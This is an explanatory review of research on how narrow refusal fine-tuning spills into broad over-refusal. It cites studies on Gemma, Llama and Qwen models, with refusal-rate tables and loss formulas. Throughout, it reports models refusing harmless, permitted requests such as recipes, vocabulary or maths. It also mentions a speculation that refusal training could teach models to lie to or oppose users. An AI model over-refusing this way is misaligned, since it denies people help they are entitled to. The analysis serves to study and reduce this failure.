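# Narrow fine-tuning on abstention and its spillover into broader reticence

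## What abstention training is and what counts as spillover

In the study of language models, abstention means declining to give the answer a user asked for. Developers train models further on examples of declining so that a chatbot won't explain how to build a weapon, invent a medical citation or give legal advice that its operator never approved. These examples usually cover a narrow set of situations, and experiments have produced widely different results on how far the effect spreads beyond them.

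A company might train its assistant to decline legal questions, then find that it also declines to summarize a contract or provide a recipe. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report a similar result in *C-ΔΘ*. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on about 700 requests for legal opinions, each paired with a refusal. The model refused 0.4% of harmless prompts before the training and 90.8% afterwards.

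### How the training works

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next word in a text. Developers first fit the weights to a huge body of text, then adjust them to make the model behave like an assistant. Models learn most of their refusal habits in this second phase. Fine-tuning is any further round of adjustment, by the original developer or a customer.

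In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. They usually compute the training error (the "loss") only on the response, as in Soligo's (2025) set-up. In safety training, the example response typically opens with a refusal and then gives a reason, a pattern that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found in most of the refusals it sampled from one safety-tuning dataset.

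LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does the same thing with less computation. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which it trains: $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA at that width with just 50 example responses per trait, and usually shifted the intended trait. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, reports some evidence that LoRA causes fewer needless refusals than retraining all the weights, though the Gemma model above still collapsed into refusing under LoRA.

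In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable, so training doesn't require example responses. Hunter and colleagues used ten prompts per step, with eight answers to each, and a second language model as the grader. If the grader rewards declining, the model will learn to decline, in whatever wording scores well.

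### Why the effect might travel

The company's 700 legal refusals contain nothing about recipes, so a model can fit them perfectly whether it has learned to decline legal questions or to decline all questions. The forum post *Narrow finetuning is different* calls this problem underspecification. The loss measures behaviour on the training prompts and leaves most of the model's behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. Developers can rule out the broader habit by adding contrast examples, which are prompts that resemble the refused ones but come with a helpful answer, such as the contract with its summary.

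The same post warns against overgeneralizing from narrow experiments. Frontier companies train on broad mixtures of tasks that include ordinary answers to ordinary requests, which should limit unintended habits. A result like the one on Gemma therefore probably overstates the danger for a large commercial model. It applies much more closely to a model that a customer trains on one narrow dataset through a fine-tuning service and then deploys.

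Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning could make models refuse too much; Wen and colleagues list several such reports. The question broadened after February 2025, when Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described "emergent misalignment". A model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, according to the abstract that Willison (2025) reproduced. A commenter on an AI safety forum then asked whether refusal training could go wrong in the same way. The commenter speculated that "be evil" might be easier to learn than "write bad code". If so, "oppose the user", "lie to the user" or "evade the question" might be easier to learn than "decline harmful requests", and any of them could produce the right refusals during training. The commenter suggested writing test prompts for each of these habits and comparing an ordinary model with a deployed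 refusal-trained model and with one trained much harder to refuse, but reported no results.

### Grounds for declining

A model can decline to answer for several reasons, and training usually targets one of them. A safety refusal, the most familiar kind, happens when answering would hurt someone or break the developer's policy. A knowledge refusal happens when the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories, grouped roughly the same way under "should not" and "cannot."

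Product scope is another ground for abstaining. A bank may instruct its assistant to discuss only banking, which puts a question about football off limits even though it is harmless and answerable. There is little evidence on this ground, and von Recum and colleagues, who have a category for it, left it out of their filtered data, partly because most public training datasets don't include the operator's instructions.

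Wen and colleagues hold that a model should abstain when a user asks for its personal opinions or values. That seems reasonable for a question like "whom would you vote for?", but less so for a question about the evidence on a politically charged subject.

The grounds for refusal overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture can't comply and perhaps shouldn't. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the grounds also interact in training. Models that learned knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second kept their general ability and still declined where they should. Models trained on the same datasets in the reverse order also had high rates of safety refusal, but they became substantially worse at general tasks and at answering factual questions correctly. The paper's explanation is that safety training can suppress answering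 in general when knowledge-refusal training follows it.

### Forms of reticence

Models also withhold information in different ways, all of which are called "reticence" here. For example, a tenant might ask whether a landlord may keep the deposit. A flat refusal states that the model can't help with legal matters. An indirect refusal recommends a tenants' association and leaves the question unanswered. Hedging includes a usable answer but makes it hard to find among disclaimers and "it depends". Deflection moves to a related subject, such as the history of tenancy law. Omission is the hardest to spot because the reply looks complete but leaves out something important, such as the deadline for making a claim.

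Researchers don't agree on which of these to count. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky, sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Indirect refusals include any reply that offers an alternative and ignores the original question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses these labels and counts both kinds of refusal in its over-refusal rate. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, treat ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. Kasliwal and colleagues used a language model to judge replies, with instructions to count a general explanation as an answer even when it replaced the specific thing requested.

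When a tenant gets a lecture on tenancy law, the response may count as a refusal, a different kind of failure or an answer, depending on the definitions used. Almost no definition covers responses that leave information out without saying so. *OR-Bench*, for example, counts any direct attempt at a response as a direct answer, however inaccurate. A refusal rate that stays flat after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model is as forthcoming as before.

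Some replies both decline to answer and give an answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts these mixed responses separately. In some conditions its trained models refused almost every time, but their rate of clean abstention, meaning refusal without an answer, was lower than their refusal rate.

### Measuring the change

Spillover is the change in the abstention rate on prompts outside the training domain, minus the change that neutral fine-tuning produces on the same prompts. Write $A_M(D)$ for the share of prompts in a set $D$ that model $M$ declines. Then

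$$\text{spillover}(D) = \big[A_{\text{abstain}}(D) - A_{\text{original}}(D)\big] - \big[A_{\text{neutral}}(D) - A_{\text{original}}(D)\big]$$

where "abstain" is the model after abstention training and "neutral" is a copy that went through the same training on data with no particular target. The original model cancels out, which leaves $A_{\text{abstain}}(D) - A_{\text{neutral}}(D)$.

The neutral copy matters because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's behavior. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of three models on data designed not to bring out any particular trait, and the models' traits shifted anyway. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, became slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. Kaplan (2026) uses a similar safeguard in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comparing models he trained on harmful medical advice with both the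 original models and models he trained on correct medical advice.

If neutral training tends to reduce refusals, comparing the abstention-trained model only with the original will understate spillover. If the original declines 10% of some harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, the neutral copy 6% and the abstention-trained model 12%, the raw change is two percentage points but the spillover is six. This hardly matters for large effects. Kasliwal and colleagues compare their Gemma model only with the original, but ordinary drift could not plausibly explain a 90-point rise. Hunter and colleagues use "spillover" differently, to mean the raw change from the original model, and report the neutral runs separately.

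### Wanted and unwanted generalization

Spillover is not bad in itself. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for one kind of weapon hopes that it will refuse requests for another kind too. Whether a given refusal is welcome depends on what the model should have done:

| | Model answered | Model declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | Correct help | Over-refusal or over-abstention; outside the training domain, unwanted generalization |
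| **Should decline** | Missed abstention | Correct abstention; outside the training domain, wanted generalization |

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request that the model should fulfil. Over-abstention means saying "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered correctly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a test set on this grid, with 50 prompts from each cell. A single abstention rate sums the grid's right-hand column, so it can rise by the same amount whether a model has become safer or useless.

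One of the two kinds of generalization can occur with little of the other. Kasliwal and colleagues also tried a more selective method, which changes under 5% of the weights, on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They targeted requests for help with crime. Refusals of hateful requests rose too, from 76.2% to 95.0%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

Clearly harmful prompts are easy to assign to a row because the developer has a policy on them. For factual questions, the row depends on the model. A history question belongs in the top row if the model can answer it correctly and in the bottom row if the model would give a made-up answer, so researchers have to test the model before they can label the question. People disagree about which row contested opinions belong in, and measurement can't resolve that disagreement.

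### Three possible outcomes

Training a model to abstain on a narrow set of prompts may make it abstain more broadly. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated their refusal-only training across six models and five categories of harm, and the trained models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts.

Learned abstention may spread only to prompts that resemble the training data. The image models in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* learned to refuse when a picture didn't contain the evidence needed to answer a question. Two of the training methods raised the refusal rate in the study's baseline condition to between 83.9% and 94.9%. The study detected no false refusals on a set of harmless controls and no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark, but it wasn't precise enough to rule out a small effect.

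Abstention may also fail to spread where the developer wants it to. A model that has learned to admit ignorance about recent elections might still invent drug dosages. The research that Wen and colleagues survey is split on how common this is. One group argued that knowing when to decline is a general skill that carries over between tasks, while another found that abstention training transferred poorly across subjects and models. A single model can show both this failure and over-refusal, since the two errors are in different rows of the table.

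## Training only on refusals in one harm category

The Gemma model that came to refuse 90.8% of harmless prompts came from one run of a baseline method that Kasliwal and colleagues compared with their own, more selective way to make models refuse. The baseline, which they called Refusal-SFT, was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals. They ran it 30 times, on six models and five categories of request, using only refusals as training examples.

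### The experiment

The experiments used three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights and three Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion. All six were instruction-tuned, so they already behaved as assistants and declined some requests. The harm categories were crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. For each run, the researchers took about 700 prompts from one category and paired every prompt with a stock refusal, so the training data contained no helpful answers. The refusals came from a pool of more than 100 that included "I must politely decline" and "I can't assist with that".

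Training used LoRA at rank 32 for four epochs, about 350 updates for a Llama model and 700 for a Gemma model. Each model was then tested on 500 new prompts from the trained category and 500 general harmless prompts.

The dataset's prompts are harmless instructions rewritten to fit each harm category. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for words about plotting a heist in the crime set, and a request for "three terms defining a court verdict" in the legal set. The paper labels both rewrites harmful, but the legal one is a vocabulary question. A model that learns to refuse it is close to refusing the original instruction too.

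The trained models refused 93% to 100% of the harmful prompts. They also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of the harmless ones, up from 0.4% to 1.4% before training. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 18.6% after training on hate, 57.0% on crime, 68.6% on sexual content, 83.4% on health and 90.8% on legal opinions. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B refused more than 91% of harmless prompts whichever category they were trained on. Some models refused harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate. After training on legal opinions, for example, Gemma-3-12B refused 95.2% of legal prompts and 95.2% of harmless ones.

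The differences between categories seem to depend on how often the model refused each kind of prompt before training. The original Gemma-3-4B refused 64.6% of hateful prompts, 34.8% of crime prompts, 8.0% of sexual prompts, 4.6% of health prompts and 1.0% of legal prompts. The less it had refused a category, the more it over-refused after training on that category. A model that already refuses most hateful requests can fit the training data by refusing somewhat more of them, but if it answers nearly every legal question, it has to learn to refuse them almost from scratch. These are only five data points, though, and the pattern is much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where over-refusal was 92.8% after training on hate and 98.0% after training on legal opinions.

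### Why refusing everything fits the data

The training loss depends only on how probable the stock refusal is after each training prompt. Write $r(x)$ for the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$ at all, and $w(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it uses the particular wording $y$, given that it refuses. Over $N$ training prompts the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ln r(x_i) + \ln w(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

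Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of refusing a given legal question. The first term is then −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. Raising the chance of refusal to 99% reduces the term to about 0.01. At each step, the training algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss on the next batch of prompts, then makes a change of that kind.

Many different changes to the model would reduce $L$. Some raise the chance of refusal only on legal prompts, and others raise it on any prompt. If both raise $r$ equally on the 700 legal prompts, they reduce $L$ equally. Because $L$ sums over only the legal prompts, the chance of refusing a recipe request can rise from 0.4% to 90% without increasing $L$, and no later training step will bring it back down.

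The indiscriminate change may also be easier to learn. Every training example is a refusal and so reinforces it, whereas only prompts that mention contracts reinforce a change tied to the word "contract". Kasliwal and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they give a similar explanation, that training without compliant examples to offset the refusals increases the model's general tendency to refuse.

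Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective for safety training with the missing term in place:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of example. If the model has a 90% chance of refusing a harmless training prompt, that prompt adds at least 2.3 to the second sum (before weighting), compared with 0.004 if the chance is 0.4%. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the second sum, which is the only term that penalizes over-refusal.

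They tried both settings on an "uncensored" Llama 3, which refuses very little. To make test prompts, they asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from the harmful training prompts and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before training and all of them after training with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, which gave harmless examples most of the weight, it still refused 71.4%.

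Training data that contain only refusals don't determine how broadly the model refuses. That depends on the starting weights, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of training.

### Subtracting a model trained to comply

Kasliwal and colleagues compared Refusal-SFT with a method that also uses a deliberately compliant model. They trained one copy of the original to refuse the harmful prompts and another copy to agree to them, with openings such as "Sure! Allow me to". They then subtracted the compliant copy's weights from the refusing copy's and added the difference to the original:

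$$\theta' = \theta_0 + k\,(\theta_{\text{refuse}} - \theta_{\text{comply}})$$

The researchers could set the strength $k$ to any value after training, so they could try several without retraining. The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as replying to these prompts with a short stock phrase.

The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful ones. The last column is for the authors' preferred method, which also limits which weights can change.

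| Category | Original | Refusals only | Subtraction, $k = 1.0$ | Subtraction, $k = 1.5$ | Restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.4 / 34.8 | 57.0 / 99.8 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 2.8 / 90.8 |
| Hate | 0.4 / 64.6 | 18.6 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 1.2 / 91.0 |
| Health | 0.4 / 4.6 | 83.4 / 99.4 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 9.6 / 52.2 |
| Legal | 0.4 / 1.0 | 90.8 / 99.2 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 11.2 / 36.8 |
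| Sexual | 0.4 / 8.0 | 68.6 / 99.6 | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 3.2 / 74.2 |

At a strength of 1.0, the models refused only 1.0% to 4.2% of harmless prompts, but the rate rose sharply at higher strengths. For health, it went from 4.2% at 1.0 to 40.2% at 1.5 and 89.2% at 2.0.

The way the models generated text probably contributed to the jump. Kasliwal and colleagues had them always pick the most probable next word. The chance of a refusal can then rise a long way without changing the output, until a refusal becomes the most likely opening for many prompts at around the same strength. They also tested strengths only in steps of 0.5, so the change may be more gradual than it appears in the table.

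Subtracting one copy from the other doesn't remove a general push towards refusal. If one has drifted towards refusing everything and the other towards accepting everything, the difference between them contains both drifts added together. The results at high strength are consistent with this: at 2.0, the legal model refused 96.6% of legal prompts and 86.4% of harmless ones, close to the 99.2% and 90.8% from training on refusals alone. Refusal-SFT may have changed the model in much the same way but too strongly, with no strength setting to lower afterwards. Stopping the training early might have helped, but the paper gives results only for the end of the fourth epoch.

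### Restricting which weights move

For the preferred method, the researchers first ran the original model on each training prompt twice, once with a refusal opening attached and once with a compliant one. They used the two runs to estimate how much each output channel in the last layer of each MLP block contributed to the difference in the predicted next word. They kept the 15% or 20% of channels with the highest scores, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights, and froze everything else. Then they trained the two copies and subtracted as before.

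Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the resulting models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful prompts. The paper reports a range of 0.6% to 12.8% for harmless prompts, but its full results include a rate of 15.8% for Gemma-2-9B and legal opinions.

These low figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the strength. For each model and category, they looked for the setting that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under 10%, or under 15% for health and legal opinions. Refusal-SFT had no equivalent adjustment. The share of harmful prompts a model refuses within the limit is a fairer measure of the method, and it is often small for health and legal opinions. Gemma-3-12B, for example, refused only 14.2% of the harmful health prompts.

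It is also unclear how much the choice of weights matters. As a control, the researchers applied subtraction to the same type of layer without selecting channels. On Llama-3.1-8B and crime, selecting channels worked much better, with 2.6% of harmless prompts refused against 15.4% for the control, and almost the same rate of harmful-prompt refusal. On Gemma-3-4B and crime, the control was nearly as selective, refusing 3.0% of harmless prompts against 2.8% with selected channels, but it refused fewer harmful prompts, 83.0% against 90.8%. Editing the channels with the *lowest* scores led to refusal of 2.8% of harmless prompts and 79.8% of harmful ones. Unrestricted subtraction at a strength of 1.0 also did about as well as the restricted method in some rows of the table. On Gemma-3-4B, most of the improvement over Refusal-SFT probably came from the compliant copy and the adjustable strength.

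### Refusals in other harm categories

Strengthening refusal in one category also strengthened it in the others. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, using 440 prompts in 44 categories. They grouped these to match their own five categories, in some cases adding neighbouring subjects. They ran this test on the restricted-weight models, so it says nothing directly about Refusal-SFT. The figures below are the percentages that Gemma-3-4B refused, rounded to whole numbers, with a column for each category the researchers had strengthened:

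| Test prompts | Original | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 64 | 93 | 85 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Hate and related | 65 | 93 | 84 | 91 | 86 | 94 |
| Health | 10 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Legal and related | 30 | 95 | 55 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Sexual and related | 70 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 90 | 98 |

The category a model was strengthened on made surprisingly little difference. The model strengthened on crime refused 95% of the legal prompts, while the one strengthened on legal opinions refused 75%. In four of the five prompt categories, a model strengthened on a different category refused more often than the matching one. Small samples account for some of this, since the health category had ten prompts, but refusals rose for every combination of model and prompt category. The method selects heavily overlapping sets of weights for different categories, which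 may partly explain why refusals rose across all of them.

None of this is over-refusal in itself, because the benchmark consists of requests that its creators think a model should decline. The crime model still refused only 2.8% of general harmless prompts. Requests for health and legal advice are less clear-cut, since many developers want their models to answer them.

However, a model that refuses everything would also show a rise across harm categories. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spread alongside severe over-refusal. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words or subjects,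 up from 2% before training. The researchers conclude that they can't separate the gain in safety from the rise in false refusals.

### How much depends on the set-up

Stock phrases are an obvious possible cause of the collapse in Refusal-SFT. *Refuse without Refusal* splits safety-training responses into the boilerplate refusal and the reason given for it. Training on the boilerplate made models rely on surface cues, like the word "shoot" in both "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and a question about shooting a person. Training on the reasons alone led to fewer false refusals, with similar safety. The responses in Refusal-SFT contained only boilerplate, so some over-refusal was to be expected.

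However, the experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues shows that stock phrases aren't necessary. They instructed their model to write its own refusals to the training prompts, and a second model checked them. The 74% comes from a run on refusals alone, with a tenth of Refusal-SFT's learning rate but 40,401 examples instead of 700. They repeated the run with a second random seed, and after 12 epochs the two models refused 70% of XSTest's safe prompts on average. The models also refused 64% of harmless political questions, such as one about a border agency's role in a refugee policy. Many XSTest prompts invite false refusals, so its figures aren't comparable with Refusal-SFT's rates on general harmless prompts.

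The amount of training and the model's existing behavior seem to matter more. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single refusal for ten epochs, at a fifth of the learning rate used in Refusal-SFT. One was a Llama-2-7B chat model that had started complying with 15.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on database queries. Training it on one refusal to explain how to bypass security checks reduced this to zero. Its scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (45.78 to 45.76), and MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of ten (7.15 to 7.16). GPT-4.1 gave a similar result with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

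A model that refused everything would have failed both tests, so refusal-only training doesn't necessarily make a model refuse everything. The result is weaker evidence about milder over-refusal, because neither test is designed to detect when a model mistakes harmless requests for dangerous ones. The researchers also chose their example from 256 candidates, using a procedure that favoured preserving the model's other behaviour. And they were restoring a boundary between what to refuse and what to answer that the model had already learned. Gemma-3-4B almost never refused legal questions before its training, so Kasliwal and colleagues were training it to learn a new boundary from refusals alone.

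The wording of the test prompts could exaggerate the problem. If the harmless test prompts in Refusal-SFT come from the same pool of instructions as the harmful rewrites, as the dataset's design suggests, they share much of their phrasing with the prompts the model learned to refuse. Xue and colleagues tested the effect of this resemblance by training models on refusals alone. Their Llama 2 model refused 94.7% of the harmless rewrites closest to the training prompts and 61.9% of looser paraphrases that dropped some details. For the "uncensored" Llama 3, looser paraphrasing made little difference, and the model still refused 96.4% of those prompts. Models might refuse everyday requests unrelated to the training prompts less often than the headline figures suggest, but probably still too often for a usable product.

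Larger models didn't do reliably better within the range that Kasliwal and colleagues covered. After training on health, Gemma-3-12B refused 98.0% of harmless prompts and Gemma-3-4B refused 83.4%. The experiment can't show how today's leading commercial models, which are far larger, would respond. Each of the 30 runs used only one random seed. In the runs that López-Ávila and colleagues repeated, changing the seed moved the XSTest rate by up to eight percentage points, which could change the order of some categories but couldn't produce a jump from 0.4% to 90.8%.

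The measurements are biased towards counting refusals. The researchers cut off every reply after 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, so a model that opened with a refusal and then answered anyway would count as refusing. They also used two automated judges and recorded a refusal if either detected one. But the same procedure found refusals in at most 1.4% of the original models' replies to harmless prompts, so false alarms on ordinary answers must be rare. Keyword matching, which Xue and colleagues used, tends to undercount refusals instead. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that the size of this undercount in fine-tuned models depends on each model's style.

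### Refusals within an ordinary training mix

*FalseReject* (2025), a project to reduce over-refusal, used training data closer to an ordinary mix, with about 12,000 general examples and 1,300 safety examples. Refusal-SFT included no helpful answers in any run, so it doesn't show how much a model would over-refuse with that mix, or how large the share of refusals must be before a model collapses.

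The refusals themselves may offer little protection against collapse, so avoiding it would depend on the rest of the training mix. Adding helpful examples doesn't always prevent collapse, though. Xue and colleagues trained one model on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions, and it still refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems.

A customer who fine-tuned a model on refusals alone and tested it only on harmful prompts wouldn't notice the collapse, because all 30 Refusal-SFT models would have passed that test.

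## Adding a small share of safety refusals to ordinary training data

Developers usually mix a few hundred or a few thousand refusals into a much larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers, so a model that refused everything would fit most of the data badly. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested how many refusals such a mixture needs and what happens when it contains too many.

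### The dose

Their main experiments used LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with no training as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The largest set made up 9% of the training data. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had used to provoke an earlier chatbot, such as "How do I break into a house?", and rephrased them as instructions. GPT-3.5 then wrote the responses, most of which were refusals.

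Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. For the full comparison, they used a second model they had trained to rate harm from 0 to 4. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell much further with 500 to 1,000. With 500, the average score for replies to malicious instructions was 1.22. That number means little on its own, because the rating model also gave high harm scores to replies to harmless instructions.

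False refusals rose with the number of safety examples in the training data. The researchers tried each model on 50 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and the model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with what they called exaggerated safety. This did not show up on standard benchmarks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

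Newer models behave similarly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used the same method with 1,000 safety examples, about 5% of the mixture. Qwen2.5-7B then replied safely to 95% of harmful prompts and Llama-3-8B to 93%. But Qwen refused 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench, while Llama refused 21% and 41%.

They also measured how likely a smaller Qwen model was, over the course of training, to refuse to describe how a hurricane forms. The probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. A shift that small would usually not show up in a count of visible refusals.

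The number of ordinary examples doesn't reliably predict how well they protect a model. The model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals and a similar number of Alpaca instructions still refused nearly all maths problems. The weighting may explain the difference. If every example counts equally, 500 refusals among 20,000 ordinary instructions make up about 2% of the training data, but Xue and colleagues weighted the refusals separately. They also started from a different kind of model, one already trained as an assistant.

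### Words that accompany refusals

A model trained on refusals may treat a question about how to "kill a Python process" as a threat, although the phrase means stopping a running program. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) attributed such mistakes to lexical overfitting. If "kill" appears in the safety data almost entirely in dangerous requests, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever it sees the word, regardless of what the user wants to kill.

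The XSTest benchmark contains 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts made by slightly editing them. Llama 2 70B, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Meta hadn't published the model's training data, so the researchers couldn't check whether words in that data caused the refusals.

Associations between words and refusals don't explain some of their results on their own. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a film or a game, though it usually recognized the context. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It seems to have understood the question and applied too broad a rule. Removing Meta's system prompt cut outright refusals from 38% to 14%, even though the weights, and therefore any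 such associations, stayed the same.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) could check the training data because they studied Tülu 3, whose developers had released all of it. The mixture has about 940,000 examples from many datasets, and the model picked up coincidental patterns in them. For example, one coding dataset contains 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate", and Tülu 3 tends to answer formally worded questions with code. In several other examples, the response is a refusal to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about the phone.

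Their most careful experiment concerned CoCoNot, a dataset from *The Art of Saying No*, a 2024 study by Faeze Brahman and colleagues on when models should not comply. Tülu 3's mixture includes about 11,000 CoCoNot prompts, which teach it to push back against users. Around 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to "correct" true statements in the same format, for example by denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

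Murray and colleagues then varied the numbers of these corrections and of true invention questions with proper answers in the training data. Removing corrections or adding true questions reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced false denials, so its other examples of pushing back had contributed. A false denial isn't quite a refusal, but the experiment shows that a narrow pattern in the data caused a broader habit, which the XSTest results could only suggest.

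The same researchers built an automated search for prompts that bring out such habits. All 75 prompts it kept for GPT-5.1 and all 75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew unwarranted refusals, but only one did for Claude Opus 4.5. The search looks for failures, so users wouldn't see refusals at these rates. Sonnet refused to write a routine function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because of the financial vocabulary. In the invention experiment, Tülu 3 made false denials less often when almost any earlier exchange came before the question, which suggests that tests with one short question may exaggerate the problem.

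Refusals can also depend too much on whether a request is phrased as a question or an instruction. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions instead of the rephrased instructions, the model complied more often with harmful instructions. It refused "How do I break into a house?" more reliably than an instruction to write a guide to breaking into one.

### Is it really the words?

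Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts of a harmful training prompt. If a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video, the triggers include making a video and the phrase "Can you help me". Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with any part of the prompt.

The researchers rewrote their training prompts to remove the harm, and the trained models refused most of these harmless rewrites. They also had GPT-4o write three further versions of each rewrite. The first kept every person, object and action but could use different words, the second could drop one of these elements, and the third could drop any of them. The "uncensored" Llama 3, trained with most of the weight on harmless examples, refused 71.4% of the original rewrites and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the three versions, in that order.

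Rewording the prompts therefore had almost no effect, but removing content had a large one, so the model was responding mainly to the subject of the request. The reworded prompts kept many of the same nouns, such as "filing cabinet", so the test can't fully separate the effect of wording from that of subject matter. Still, the results suggest that "lexical overfitting" is too narrow a name for the problem.

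A second test compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each question in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, the researchers found the triggers with the most similar activations. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered were. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than the rewriting test because it is only a correlation. The result also comes from a Llama 2 model trained on refusals alone.

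### The wording of the refusal

The effect of safety data depends on its responses as well as its prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effect of the responses by rewriting them while keeping the harmful prompts the same. The researchers mixed 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset with 1,024 ordinary ones from Alpaca, so safety examples made up 20% of the total. A language model rewrote each safety response in a standard form, one short refusal followed by at least two sentences of reasons, and then produced the variants.

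The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training beforehand. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts that sound risky, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones. All figures are percentages of prompts the model answered.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
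| Refusal in the middle of the reasons | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal in 15 different wordings, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |

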